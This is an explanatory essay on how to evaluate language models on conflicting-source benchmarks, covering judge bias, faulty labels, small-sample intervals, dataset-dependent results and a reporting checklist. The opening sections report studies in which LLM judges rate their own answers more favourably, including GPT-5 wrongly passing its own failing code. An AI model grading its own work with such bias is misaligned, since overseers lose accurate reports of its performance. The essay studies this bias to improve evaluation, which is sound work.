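The first judge in the rerun was also the model that wrote the answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank it got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference between them.

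All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so it doesn't depend on labels. One possible reason is that a model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that was easy for the judges to predict.

The CONFLICTS judge gives a pass or fail instead of a ranking, but a pass/fail judge can still favor its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes/no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test if it had written the code itself. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge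 of code, so this ratio compares two small error rates. Most other judges showed much weaker preferences, and Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers in a medical test. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Self-preference can't explain why scores rose in the rerun, because the original judge was also the model that wrote the answers. Self-preference is a bigger problem when comparing models, such as whether Gemini 2.5 Flash handles conflict better than GPT-4o, than when comparing prompts for the same model. Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't a fully independent check, since it comes from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

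### When the label is wrong

A correct response can also lose marks because the benchmark's label is wrong. ConflictScore is Liu and colleagues' method for finding disputed claims. They examined 50 randomly chosen errors it made on ConflictBench, about a third of the total.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated label | 28 |
| A source that contradicts itself | 11 |
| Mistaken inference by the model | 6 |
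| Confusion between people or things | 5 |

In one case, the benchmark labelled a passage as supporting the claim that surfing would be added to the Olympics, but the passage was about sports that applied in 2008 and didn't list surfing among them. In another, a page on whether cats understand human emotions gave arguments for both sides and then concluded that cats can't read minds. The benchmark labelled the page as supporting the claim that cats understand human emotions, while the model labelled it as contradicting that claim. It's hard to call either label simply wrong.

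If the same share of all the errors came from bad labels, correcting them would raise the method's accuracy from 93% to about 97%. However, Liu and colleagues were judging their own method, so an independent reviewer might find fewer bad labels. They also examined only cases where the model and the label disagreed, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong in the same way, which the benchmark counted as correct.

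None of the older datasets behind ConflictBench reports how often people agreed on its labels. In ConflictingQA, two language models had to agree on each page's label, so any mistake that both made would remain. It would help if people rechecked a random sample of items, including those where the model and the label agree. Gold answers that may change over time also need a date.

### How much can a small test show?

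Even with perfect labels and an impartial judge, a score would vary with the choice of queries. The usual estimate of this uncertainty for a score *p* on *n* queries is:

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 406 queries and a score near 50%, this gives a margin of about 4.8 points either way. A smaller difference can still be meaningful when two systems answer the same queries, because the difficulty of the queries then affects both scores. In the rerun, using predicted types raised the score by 3.7 points, as 15 more answers changed from fail to pass than from pass to fail. That gain was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.032). But Khatri and colleagues made many such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so they warn that a few results this strong would appear by chance.

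Only four of the 406 queries involve misinformation, so each one that a system labels correctly adds 25 points to its recall for that type. If a system gets all four right, the confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are often too narrow for small tests, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For four correct out of four, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. For two out of four, it runs from 15% to 85%, which is too wide to rank systems.

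Repeating the four queries would show how consistent a model is, but not how it handles other false pages. Consistency is still worth checking, since Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 3.4% of its conflict types when given identical requests.

### Opposite conclusions about changing facts

A result can be statistically solid and still depend on the dataset. On the DYNAMICQA benchmark, text in the prompt overrode a model's memory less easily for facts that change over time than for stable facts, but on the MULAN benchmark it did so more easily. Both benchmarks test conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, not conflicts between sources.

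*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, March 2026) tested the measures from two benchmarks, DYNAMICQA and MULAN, on each other's data. DYNAMICQA measures how far the added text shifts the range of answers a model gives, while MULAN measures how often the model replaces a remembered answer with the one in the text.

| Measure | On DYNAMICQA's data | On MULAN's data |
|---|---|---|
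| DYNAMICQA's | Temporal facts harder for all three models | Temporal facts easier for all three |
| MULAN's | Temporal facts harder for three of four models | Temporal facts easier for all four |

Each conclusion held on its own data but not on the other benchmark's. The data seem to matter more than the measure, and a likely reason is that the two teams identified temporal facts differently. The DYNAMICQA team counted how often Wikipedia's editors had changed a fact. But editors also correct mistakes and reword names, and some of the "temporal" questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, only one higher than the count for stable facts. The MULAN team chose kinds of facts that can have different values at different times.

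Model size also affected the result. On MULAN's data, temporal facts were clearly easier to update for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the 1-billion and 12-billion versions showed almost no difference. Dey and colleagues also found an error in DYNAMICQA's scoring code. The code compared answers given without any text to a deliberately wrong answer as well as the right one. Fixing it raised those accuracy scores by between 67% and 84% of their original values, but the main conclusion stayed the same.

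A claim about "temporal facts" needs support from more than one dataset and a clear definition of "temporal". The same applies to benchmarks of conflicting sources, which often take each conflict type from a different dataset.

### Are the questions like real searches?

The overall CONFLICTS score doesn't estimate how often a search engine would respond well, because Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to turn up conflicting sources. More than a third of the queries come from ConflictingQA and were written by GPT-4, so they may not resemble what users ask.

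The mix of queries can change which system scores higher. On CONFLICTS, predicting the conflict type raised the overall score of the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.3 points, despite a small loss on queries without a conflict. The result would reverse if, in real use, 90% of queries had no conflict, 4% had complementary answers, 3% had conflicting opinions, and 3% had outdated or false sources. With the same success rate on each type, the model would score 77.2% without a predicted type and 75.0% with one.

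Those proportions are invented. To find the real ones, researchers would need to label a random sample of actual searches. They could still use a curated benchmark to measure performance on each type of conflict, then weight the results by how often each type appears in the random sample.

### What a careful evaluation should report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use LLM judges. For tests of conflicting sources, the minimum should include:

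- The exact versions of the answering model and the judge, the dates of the runs, and the full judge prompt with its examples, including whether the judge saw the sources.
- Results from at least one judge outside the answering model's family.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity against human verdicts, measured separately for each system or prompt, with enough failed answers to estimate both.
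- How often people agreed on the benchmark's labels, as raw agreement and kappa, and how many labels a recheck found to be wrong.
- The score and number of queries for each conflict type, with intervals suited to small samples and paired comparisons where systems answer the same queries.
- How the researchers chose the queries, and whether the main result holds on a second dataset and with a different mix of conflict types.
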